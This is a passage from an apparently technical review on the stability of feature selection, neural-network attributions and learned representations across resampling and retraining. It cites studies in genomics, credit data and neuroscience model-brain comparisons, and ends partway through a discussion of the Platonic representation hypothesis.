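In the two-predictor example, suppose the lasso selects exactly one of x1 and x2 in each half-sample. Each predictor is then selected in about 50% of the half-samples, so neither reaches a threshold of 60%, even though one of them is selected every time. If the lasso instead selected one of ten interchangeable features each time, each feature would be selected in about 10% of the half-samples.

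Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this can happen. In their setting, an unrecorded variable has a strong effect on the outcome, and the data contain two equally good measurements of it and an unrelated feature with a weaker effect. For certain effect sizes, as the sample grows and the measurements become more precise, the lasso first selects one of the two measurements, each with a probability of about one half, and then selects the weaker feature. In stability selection, the share of resamples in which the weaker feature is selected therefore approaches 100%, while each measurement's share approaches 50%. This ranking is the reverse of what an analyst would want for prediction, since either measurement predicts better than the weaker feature.

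They found the same pattern in simulated data with 200 cases, ten measurements of Z (each correlated 0.9 with Z), ten weaker features and 80 noise features. Many of the weaker features had higher shares than the measurements of Z.

To remedy this, they first group similar features, then count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already suggested counting selections for sets of related features. In the two-predictor example, the pair would have a share of 100%. Shah and Samworth's bounds still hold, with groups in place of features. Faletto and Bien then replace each selected group with a weighted average of its members for prediction.

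Grouping requires the analyst to know or estimate which features belong together. It also changes the conclusion from "x1 matters" to "x1 or x2, or something they both measure, matters".

### Stable but wrong

Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example in which the lasso selects an irrelevant feature every time. The outcome is x1 + x2 + noise, and x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. A third feature, x3, has no effect but has a correlation of, say, 0.6 with each of them. If the lasso used only x1 and x2, the penalty would shrink each weight from 1 to 1 − λ. The covariance of x3 with the remaining errors would then be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. This is larger than λ, so x3 enters the model at any penalty weak enough to select anything. The same happens with any correlation above 0.5.

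The lasso makes this error more consistently as the half-samples grow. The share in which it selects x3 approaches 100%, so x3 passes every threshold. The original bound doesn't apply, because the lasso treats x3 differently from other noise features. Shah and Samworth's bound applies, but it covers only features that the lasso rarely selects.

The proposed solution, the randomised lasso, varies the penalties as well as the cases by multiplying the penalty on each feature by a random factor in each run. If the penalty on x3 doubles while the others stay the same, x3 needs a covariance above 2λ to enter, so 1.2λ is not enough. In simulations with 200 cases and 200 features, x1 and x2 still appeared in nearly every run, but x3 appeared much less often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, with enough data and limited correlation between features, this method excludes all noise features and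 keeps every feature with a large enough effect. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the features themselves for the same purpose, and extends Shah and Samworth's bound to this procedure.

The proof for the randomised lasso assumes that the outcome is linear in the recorded features. If nobody had recorded x1 and x2, x3 would still predict the outcome well, and resampling would not show that x3 has no effect.

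### Does resampling help on real gene data?

Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, compared eight selection methods for predicting whether breast cancer would spread. They used four datasets, all from the same type of microarray. Four of the methods score each gene separately, including Student's t-test, which compares a gene's average activity between the two groups of patients. Two add or remove genes step by step. The other two are the lasso and the elastic net, a variant of the lasso designed to select correlated features together.

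The team ran each method once on the full training data and also in three ensemble forms, which merge the rankings from many bootstrap samples. One form averages each gene's rank, another counts how often the gene ranks near the top, as in stability selection, and the third gives extra weight to the highest ranks. This made 32 methods. For the main comparison, the team had each method select 100 genes.

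Ensembles did not significantly improve accuracy. No method predicted significantly better than 100 random genes, which fits what Venet and colleagues found for large random gene sets. The t-test had the best average accuracy and was the only method that clearly beat random selection on both accuracy and stability. Neither the elastic net nor the version of the lasso based on stability selection was significantly more stable than the ordinary lasso.

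Haury and colleagues measured stability as the share of genes that two lists had in common. They compared lists from overlapping groups of patients in one dataset, from separate groups in one dataset, and from different datasets. For one of the stepwise methods, ensembles made the lists more stable when the groups overlapped, but this advantage disappeared when the groups shared no patients. Resampling a single dataset can therefore make a method look more reproducible than it is.

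Feature lists from separate groups within one dataset agreed about as poorly as lists from different datasets. Haury and colleagues conclude that the instability came mainly from small samples rather than from differences between hospitals or laboratory procedures. Larger cohorts would reduce it, though the results suggest that differences between cohorts matter more as samples grow.

Two of the methods that score genes separately, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance, were more stable than random selection but less accurate. They tended to select genes with low activity and a few extreme values, and their selections barely depended on which patients had relapsed. They were stable because they picked up a consistent feature of the measurements that had little to do with the disease.

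The study is strong evidence against relying on resampling to fix unreliable gene lists from small datasets. It is a weaker test of stability selection, because every method had to return a fixed number of genes. Stability selection's main protection is its threshold, which lets it return few features, or none, when few recur across resamples.

In *Optimizing hybrid ensemble feature selection strategies for transcriptomic biomarker discovery*, Claude, Leclercq and colleagues (2024) combined several ways of splitting the data with thousands of models from eight kinds of classifier. They measured stability with Φ and checked the genes selected for colorectal cancer on a separate dataset of 18 patients. They report that the selected genes were stable and generalised well. These results are more favourable than those of Haury and colleagues but don't contradict them, because distinguishing tumours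 from normal tissue is an easier task.

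## Do a network's explanations survive retraining?

Resampling can show whether a method such as the lasso keeps selecting the same features. A neural network usually uses every input to some extent, so researchers explain its predictions with attributions instead. They often treat the inputs with the largest attributions as findings about genes, DNA or disease. If retraining the network with a new random seed gives the same accuracy but different attributions, those findings depend partly on the seed.

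### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares an input x with a baseline x', such as a black image, that is meant to contain no information. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up how strongly the network's output f responds to each feature along the way. The attribution of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x' + t·(x − x') ) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen or a few hundred steps. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property that *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* calls completeness. They therefore account for the whole difference between the two predictions.

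### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. For a set of features S, let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others take values from a background sample of cases. With d features, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

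where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, so the sum is an average over orderings. An exact calculation needs 2^d sets, about a million for 20 features, so popular software such as SHAP usually samples them.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same model. Take f = x1·x2², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. With the baseline as the only background case, the Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither feature changes the output without the other. Both pairs add up to 1. An experiment on retraining therefore has to use the same method and baseline throughout.

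### Separating the sources of variation

An attribution can change because the explainer samples at random, or because the training run or training data changed. To measure the explainer's noise, an analyst repeats the explanation on the same trained network and input. To measure the effect of the training run, the analyst retrains on the same data with new seeds and explains the same input, using an explainer with little or no noise. To measure the effect of the data, the analyst retrains on new samples and explains the same inputs.

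The last two measurements include the earlier sources of variation, so the analyst has to subtract them. Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 over repeated explanations of one network, 0.03 over retrained networks explained once each, and 0.05 over networks trained on new samples. The variances are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0025, so the explainer accounts for 0.0004, the training run for 0.0005 and the data for 0.0016. The subtraction assumes that the explainer's noise is independent each time. If the analyst explains every network with the same background sample, the sample's error affects every attribution but doesn't appear as variation.

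### Noise from the explainer

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the explainer seed separately. They used two small datasets (German credit applicants and diabetes) and two large ones (income and loan delinquency). The explainer drew 100 background cases, as in SHAP's own tutorials, and they ran it five times for each prediction.

When the explainer was run twice on the same prediction by the same transformer network on the loan data, the leading feature differed 43% of the time. For 68% of borrowers, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs. On the small datasets, it differed between two runs only 4% to 6% of the time. Retraining the network generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on the small datasets, and less on the large ones. One likely reason is that networks vary less between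 trainings when they have more training data, while the explainer's noise depends on its own sample size.

In a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature with weight w is w × (the feature's value − its average in the background sample), so this noise comes from error in that average. With standardised features and 100 background cases, the average has a standard error of 0.1. If two uncorrelated features both have a weight of 0.5, and their attributions should be 0.50 and 0.55, their order will be reversed in about 24% of runs. With 1,600 background cases, this falls to about 0.2%. The errors are small, but they matter when attributions are close together. On the loan data, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600.

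A larger background sample doesn't always remove the noise. With all the training cases as background, disagreement over the top three features fell to about zero for the diabetes data, which have eight features and only 256 possible feature sets. The German credit data have 16 features and 65,536 possible sets, of which the explainer sampled 1,024. For the neural networks on these data, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed in their top three.

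An explainer can also be consistent without being accurate. Hwang and colleagues summarised the background with cluster centres, which made repeated runs agree closely. But for a decision tree on the loan data, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random background samples. The cluster centres define a different average, so the explainer was consistently computing a slightly different quantity.

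An explanation method's default number of samples can be far too low. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) explained each prediction ten times with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to sampled sets of features. On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance between two explanations was in the tens of thousands at the software's default of 25 samples, but 0.21 at 125 samples. This is likely because the dataset has 30 features, and a regression on 25 samples can't determine 30 attributions. On a dataset with 16 features, the distance at 25 samples was only 0.61.

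*Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* found that most explainers of networks trained on gene activity had poor reproducibility, even when researchers applied them five times to the same network. When an explainer's results vary this way, comparing its explanations of retrained networks can't show how much the networks themselves differ.

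### Networks that differ only in their seed

Müller and colleagues reduced explainer noise by using 300 samples, then compared networks that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets (dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger ones on news articles. They kept the networks within five percentage points of the best one's accuracy in each group. Nearly all qualified except on the radar data, where 51 did. That tolerance is wide, but accuracies within each group had a standard deviation of only about one point.

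Müller and colleagues compared explanations only for cases that both networks put in the same class. With most attribution methods, the most important features varied widely from network to network. For gradient methods on tabular data, the Euclidean distances between attributions were small even where the top features differed. Some of these distances may be small because the attributions themselves are close to zero, since the team took gradients of the predicted probability, which barely changes with any input when a network is very confident.

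Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, with 1,000 networks for each of five financial datasets. Again, only the starting weights varied. The table shows results for DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks. The team ran it until the values converged. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same sign in both explanations.

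| Dataset | Input features | Share of top five in common | Identical top five | Identical top five, ensembles of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 23 | 75% | 18% | 39% |
| German credit | 70 | 68% | 11% | 27% |
| Adult income | 6 | 92% | 63% | 75% |
| Credit card default | 90 | 82% | 29% | 54% |
| Loan delinquency | 10 | 85% | 39% | 60% |

Two networks typically shared three or four of their top five features, so retraining rarely produced an entirely new explanation. But it would have changed the top five for most people in every dataset except the income data. The income result is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because that data has only six features, and any two lists of five must share at least four, ignoring signs.

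The attribution method also affects how often explanations agree. For the same networks on the FICO data, the top five features were identical in 18% of comparisons with DeepSHAP but only 6% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an input.

Scientific data show a similar range. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, ten networks made predictions from single-letter DNA variants. For a typical variant, the standard deviation of its importance across networks was 38% to 46% of its average importance, depending on the explanation method. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained from different starting weights to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The correlation between their attribution maps averaged 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's averaging removes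 fine detail, which could make the maps more alike without making them more accurate.

### Reading motifs from DNA models

Biologists train networks to predict the activity of a stretch of DNA from its sequence, then use attributions to find motifs, the short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. *Promoter sequence and architecture determine expression variability and confer robustness* applies this procedure to 600-letter sequences. The researchers scored every letter with DeepLIFT, a method that, like integrated gradients, compares the input with a reference. The program TF-MoDISco then picked out about 18,000 high-scoring fragments in one group of sequences and 22,000 in another, and merged them into 41 and 47 recurring patterns, respectively. The researchers compared these patterns with a database of known motifs.

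Pooling thousands of fragments averages out errors specific to one sequence, but not errors that the network makes every time the same pattern occurs. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, a review of such models, warns that attributions can vary with the starting weights and with when training stops, even when accuracy is similar. Scores can also move between motifs that usually occur together, as credit does between x1 and x2 in the two-predictor example.

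Redundant motifs make even a single network hard to explain. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* describes sequences with two neighbouring motifs, either of which is enough to activate a gene. If a researcher deletes one motif at a time, a correct network's prediction doesn't change, so both motifs appear irrelevant. Shapley values would give each motif half the credit.

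Some of the noise in DNA attributions comes from the way networks encode letters. Each position has four inputs, one per letter, and one of them is 1 while the other three are 0. Suppose we add 0.3 to a linear model's weights for all four letters at one position and subtract 0.3 from its constant term. Its predictions for real sequences stay the same, but every gradient at that position rises by 0.3. The data can't determine this part of the gradient, so it can differ between networks that make identical predictions. Integrated gradients has the same problem with an all-zero baseline, which is common but isn't a possible sequence. With a real sequence as the baseline, the 0.3 cancels.

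Subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position also removes this component. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* found that many apparently spurious letters around motifs had gradients pointing well away from the directions in which real sequences can vary. Correcting the gradients usually made the motifs clearer. Nobody knew the correct map for real data, so the researchers compared the corrected maps with an average over several networks. Such an average is less noisy than one network's map but can contain errors that all the networks share.

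### Drug response in leukaemia

In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's accuracy indicates how good its explanation is. They simulated outcomes so that they knew which features mattered, then trained 20 linear models, 20 neural networks and 20 sets of boosted trees on bootstrap samples of the same data. They scored each model by how many of the features that mattered it ranked near the top.

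Across all 60 models, those with lower test error tended to have better rankings, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82 in two simulated datasets. This was because some kinds of model did better than others on both measures. Among models of the same kind, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.19, and none was significant. Twenty models of each kind are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but choosing the most accurate network is not a dependable way to get the best explanation. Averaging explanations from several models identified more of the true features and gave results that varied less. Each bootstrap model had both new data and a new training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from each.

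The team then used measurements of how pairs of drugs acted on tumour cells from 285 leukaemia patients. Boosted trees predicted best, so for the final explanation the team averaged the explanations from 100 boosted-tree models, not neural networks. Many of the top-ranked genes had known roles in blood cell development. One was MEIS1, which, out of 15,377 genes, ranked second among those whose higher activity went with a stronger combined effect of the drugs.

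To check this pattern without attributions, Janizek and colleagues took lists of genes that distinguish immature from mature blood cells in a separate dataset, and found that the average activity of these genes correlated with the combined effect of many drug pairs. This is better evidence than the attributions alone because it doesn't depend on any fitted model. But the check used the same patients' drug measurements, so it isn't an independent replication.

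### What an averaged explanation describes

Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are linear in the model. If every network is explained with the same baseline or background, then

average of the M attributions = attribution of the model that averages the M outputs

In the two-predictor example, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (1, 0) for ŷ = x1 and (0, 1) for ŷ = x2. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the attribution for ŷ = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. This average correctly explains the averaged model, but neither of the two original models. It is also correct about the world if both variables affect the outcome equally, but not if only x2 does.

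The averaged model must average the same output that the attributions explain. If they explain log-odds, it must average log-odds, not probabilities. Averaging the networks' weights is different from averaging their outputs. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, averaging the weights turned two perfect networks into one that always outputs 0.

The equality fails if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, as many do when ranking features. Suppose feature A has attributions of +0.3 and −0.3 in two networks, and feature B has +0.2 in both. B ranks first by signed average (0.2 to A's 0), but A ranks first by absolute average (0.3 to B's 0.2). The absolute average measures how strongly the individual networks use a feature, but it isn't the attribution of any averaged model. Signed and absolute averages can therefore produce different gene panels from the same networks.

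Two networks can make the same predictions and still have attributions with opposite signs. Bensmail retrained a deep network with different seeds on her tumour data and found that most versions had attributions in one direction, while a minority had them reversed. She explained the output for one class, but a two-class network's prediction depends only on the difference between its two outputs. If the outputs are −s and s in one network and −3s and −s in another, the difference is 2s in both, so their predictions are the same, but the attributions for the second output have opposite signs. This may not have happened in her networks, but explaining the difference between the outputs would rule it out.

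### How much averaging helps

If M runs are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/M. An error b that all the runs share remains, so the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/M

With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, this is 0.10 for one run, 0.02 for nine and 0.011 for 90. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.01. If all the runs use the same dataset, the shared error includes any error specific to that dataset.

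In the earlier example, the explainer and the training run together contributed a variance of 0.0009, and the data contributed 0.0016. Averaging 25 networks would reduce the total standard deviation from 0.050 to 0.0404, and averaging 100 would reduce it only to 0.0401. *Interpretable deep generative ensemble learning for single-cell omics with Hydra* found a similar limit. When the researchers subsampled data on lung cells, ensembles gave more stable importance scores than single models, but using more than 25 models brought no significant improvement.

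Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, tried a less compute-intensive kind of averaging, over successive stages of one training run. They trained image classifiers from five sets of starting weights and averaged the absolute attributions over many images. Pixels with weak signals and pixels strongly correlated with others had the least stable scores. Averaging over stages made the five runs agree much better on handwritten digits but only slightly better on colour photographs. Stages of one run share their starting weights, so averaging them can leave much of the difference between runs in place.

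Gyawali and colleagues selected features by averaging scores from good models with different settings and stages of training. They compared the features with knockoffs, artificial copies that have the same correlations but no link to the outcome, and kept only features that scored clearly higher than their copies. They report that this consistently found more of the relevant features than the single best model did, in both simulated and real datasets. Averaging can therefore make a selection more accurate as well as more repeatable.

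Ley and colleagues measured agreement between separate ensembles. On the loan delinquency data, the typical chance that a person's top five gradient features stayed the same rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. On the FICO data, it took ensembles of 12 to raise that chance from about zero to 40%. The team reached the same level with two trained networks by also sampling models along a low-loss path between them and adding small random changes to the weights.

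Ensembles from one training procedure are bound to agree once they are large enough, because their averages all approach the same function. Explanations can also grow more alike as models become less accurate. This sometimes happened when Ley and colleagues added more noise to the weights, so they limited the noise to levels that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### When attributions agree

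Attributions from different runs are most likely to agree when a few features have strong effects and aren't closely correlated with other features. They also agree when training has only one possible result, as with Bensmail's logistic regressions at a given penalty, even if the Rashomon set contains very different models.

Agreement across seeds therefore shows that someone who repeats the training procedure on the same data will probably get the same explanation, which is worth knowing before spending money on a laboratory experiment. But accurate prediction may not require the features in that explanation. The networks that Teney and colleagues trained on four-tile images always used the handwritten digit, although any of the other three tiles would have been enough.

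Agreement across seeds also does not show that an explanation will hold for new data. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation in crop field trials, one for main effects and one for interactions between plant variety and environment. For each target year from 2020 to 2024, the explanations of main effects scored higher on a measure of similarity, whichever seed was used. For 2019, all five seeds gave the opposite order, so an analyst who had only that year's result would have found perfect agreement on an order that none of the next five years reproduced. The researchers varied the seed only in the stage that weights the features and kept the regression coefficients fixed, so a full refit might have varied more.

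## Do identically trained networks form the same internal representations?

Two networks can make the same predictions, and even have the same attributions, but process an input differently. Each layer of a network converts the input into a list of numbers, one per unit, called the layer's representation of the input. Neuroscientists compare these representations with brain recordings, so they need to know whether a retrained network would form the same ones.

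*Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "representational multiplicity" for differences between the representations of equally accurate networks. If two networks make different predictions for an input, their activity must differ somewhere before the output, so predictive multiplicity implies representational multiplicity. The reverse doesn't hold. One network might compute (a + b)² by adding a and b and squaring the sum, and another by adding a², 2ab and b². They give the same output for every input, but no unit in the second network represents a + b. This example is an exception to Heljakka and colleagues' argument that different representations always lead to different predictions for some possible input.

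### Three ways to compare representations

Training can put the same feature in any unit, so unit 12 in one network doesn't necessarily correspond to unit 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare networks using measures that don't depend on matching units by position.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems respond to the same stimuli. For each system, the researcher records the distance between its responses to every pair of stimuli in a table with one row and one column per stimulus. The similarity score is the correlation between the two tables. The systems can have different numbers of units, and one can be a brain.

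Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activity more directly. Let X be one system's activity, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let Y be the other's. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend for comparing networks is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

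where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other, apart from a constant factor. The denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1.

Linear regression predicts each unit in one system from a weighted sum of the units in the other, and the score is the share of variance the predictions account for. Unlike RSA and CKA scores, this score can depend on which system predicts the other.

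### Coordinates, emphasis and content

Suppose a network has two units and responds to four images: a bright animal, a dark animal, a bright vehicle and a dark vehicle. The first unit's activity is 2 for animals and −2 for vehicles. The second unit's activity is 1 for bright images and −1 for dark ones. The table compares this network with three others, using straight-line distances for RSA.

| Other network | RSA (shared variance) | CKA | Regression, other from original | Regression, original from other |
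|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same representation, rotated by 45° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ±1 for animal or vehicle, ±2 for brightness | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ±2 for animal or vehicle, nothing for brightness | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Rotation changes only the coordinates. Each unit responds to a mixture of the two features, but the distances between images stay the same, and none of the three measures is affected. The network without brightness differs in content, because no calculation on its activity can recover how bright an image was. Swapping the strengths of the two features changes the emphasis but keeps all the information. The swap doesn't affect regression, but it lowers RSA and CKA far more than the complete loss of brightness does. CKA is 0.47 after the swap and 0.97 after the loss of brightness, so neither value shows whether two networks contain the same information.

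Real networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and *Representation Biases* warns that this can bias comparisons between networks and animals or humans.

Many RSA studies define distance as one minus the correlation between two patterns of activity, and rotation does change this distance. With at least as many units as stimuli, regression can usually fit every response perfectly, whatever the units represent, so studies that use it penalise large weights and test the predictions on new stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes has a similar problem.

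### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained two image classifiers ten times each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The runs used the same images in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9% for the nine-layer network and from 77.6% to 79.0% for the seven-layer one.

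The team used RSA to compare the networks' responses to 1,000 test images, and averaged the shared variance over all 45 pairs of copies. The copies agreed closely in the first layer and diverged with depth. Shared variance fell to 44% in the nine-layer network and to 71% in the seven-layer one. In ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, it fell to 62% in one of the later layers but was 84% in the layer before the output. In the nine-layer design, changing the starting weights made about as much difference as training on entirely different images from the same categories.

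A small part of this disagreement arises because the main analysis used correlation distance, which is sensitive to rotation. Correcting for this raised the agreement slightly. Using straight-line distance instead raised it from 44% to 74%, but Mehrer and colleagues attribute some of that increase to differences in the overall strength of activity, which can hide finer differences between patterns.

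The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within a category. Comparing each category's average response, rather than responses to individual images, raised the shared variance in the last layer from 44% to 88%. Averages over random groups of images agreed less than category averages did, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase. Training rewards a network for separating cats from trucks, but not for placing one cat nearer to a second cat than to a third. Conclusions about which categories a network treats as similar are therefore more likely to hold after retraining than conclusions about individual images.

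Dropout reduced the differences between networks. Switching off 60% of units at a time during training raised shared variance in the last layer from 44% to 64.7%. Also applying dropout during testing and averaging ten distance tables for each network raised it to 67.8%. Dropout packed the images in each category more tightly around the category's average, on which the networks already mostly agreed. At a dropout rate of 80%, agreement on the averages fell to 74%.

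RSA can't show whether the remaining differences come from networks weighting the same features differently or from networks representing different features. To test this, Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from different starting weights and split each layer's activity into uncorrelated dimensions. They then used regression to predict each of the 36,596 dimensions from the activity of each of the other networks. Most dimensions could barely be predicted, and only a small share were predictable from nearly all the other networks.

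This suggests that retrained networks differ in what they represent, not just in coordinates or emphasis. However, most of the dimensions can together account for little of the activity, since a few usually account for most of the variance. Chen and Bonner add that some of the unshared dimensions may be left over from the random starting weights, which training barely changed.

### Very different networks, similar brain scores

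Neuroscientists often use a single trained network as a model of the visual system. They show the same images to the network and to people or monkeys, and use RSA or regression to score how closely the network resembles each brain area. Mehrer and colleagues point out that the score may be partly luck, because another random seed could have produced a different representation. They recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on a group of them.

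Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared how well 224 models, arranged in controlled groups, predicted brain responses. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, did about as well as transformers, which combine information from distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention. The choice of training task also made little difference when other factors were held constant. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Many models predicted brain responses about equally well although their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard ways of linking models to brains may be too flexible.

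These models resemble a Rashomon set, except that they are similar in how well they predict brain responses rather than in accuracy. So even if a transformer scores highest, that is little evidence that the visual system works like one.

### Could the scores identify the right architecture?

Nobody knows which architecture best matches a brain, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used an artificial network as the target instead. They chose the target from six candidate architectures and checked whether the candidate with the same architecture scored highest. That candidate had a different random seed from the target, except in one case where the two had identical weights. The conditions were better than in any experiment on a brain, with no measurement noise, 3,000 recorded units per layer and the right architecture always among the candidates.

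Regression identified the correct architecture for most layers, but the wrong one for several layers of three of the targets. For example, it matched some activity from ResNet-18, which has no recurrent connections, to CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist who got the same result for a brain area might have concluded that the area depends on recurrence. CKA gave the matching architecture the highest score for every target tested, though some of the others came close. The margin was large when the team measured all the target's units instead of a sample.

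Photographs and images of realistic synthetic objects separated the architectures better than images of textures and noise, even in early layers. The comparison isn't quite even, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and about 3,000 of each of the other two kinds.

Neuroscientists more often ask about a general mechanism than about an exact architecture. Han and colleagues tested this broader kind of question by comparing 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer. With CKA, the groups did not differ significantly for seven layers of a convolutional target and seven of a transformer target. An analyst who tested only one network of each type could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

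Regression scores for brain recordings may also be near their maximum. AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from a different seed. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because some brain areas may be easier to predict than some network layers. But if a network scores no higher than this when predicting another network with the same architecture, a similar score on a brain is weak evidence about the brain's architecture.

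### Rankings that change with the measure

If the original network in the earlier table were a brain, RSA and CKA would rank the model without brightness above the model with the swapped emphasis, and regression from model to brain would reverse that order. Measures also disagreed about which networks were most similar to the brain when *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared recurrent networks with two sets of recordings from monkeys. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soni and colleagues (2024) that also found inconsistent rankings. Combining scores doesn't remove the need to choose a method, because the way they are combined can also influence the conclusions (*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, 2024).

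One response is to set a stricter test. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends using several complementary measures. According to Höfling and colleagues, its main proposal is that a model should resemble a brain as closely as one person's brain resembles another's. They applied this standard to 47 models, using brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. When they used regression to compare the models with brains, the best models met or exceeded the standard in almost every brain area, and for most areas several models were statistically close to the best.

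Höfling and colleagues then compared each model's best layer for a brain area with all the other areas. A layer that matches area V4 should resemble V1 and V2 as much as V4 does. The similarities between brain areas were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with equivalent scores for one area differed sharply in how closely they resembled the others. This test is stricter than a score for a single area, but passing it would still not prove that a model performs the same computation as the brain.

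### Do capable networks converge?

The strongest argument that representations are not arbitrary comes from larger models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports this trend across architectures, and even between models trained on images and models trained on text. It suggests that networks also resemble brains because both must learn the structure of the same world.

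The hypothesis predicts a trend rather than identical representations, so it is compatible with large differences between retrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that wider networks learn more similar representations. But in the small networks that Mehrer and colleagues studied, agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy rose, so better performance does not always make representations more similar.

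Some of the reported convergence comes from the way similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the number of units even when two representations are unrelated. If two representations consist of independent random numbers for 1,024 stimuli, their CKA is about 0.33 with 512 units each and 0.80 with 4,096. The effect is smaller in real networks because their units are correlated, but it still inflates the scores of larger models. Deeper models' scores are also inflated, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score by chance.

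To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the stimuli for one of the two models many times and recalculated the best match each time. This shows how high the score can go by chance. With τ as the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.80.

When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They also measured how many of each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Chance overlap is only about 1%, whatever the number of units, and the correlation between this measure and ability stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the two models' representations became more similar in which stimuli were close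 to each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Two later papers dispute that agreement is restricted to close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement about the structure of the whole set of stimuli also grows with model capacity, even after calibration, but weakens as the comparison depends more on exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibration can itself remove a global trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, and concludes that global convergence is still an open question. All three papers support growing agreement about neighbours, but not the idea that capable models end up with exactly the same geometry.

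### The dimensions that networks share with brains

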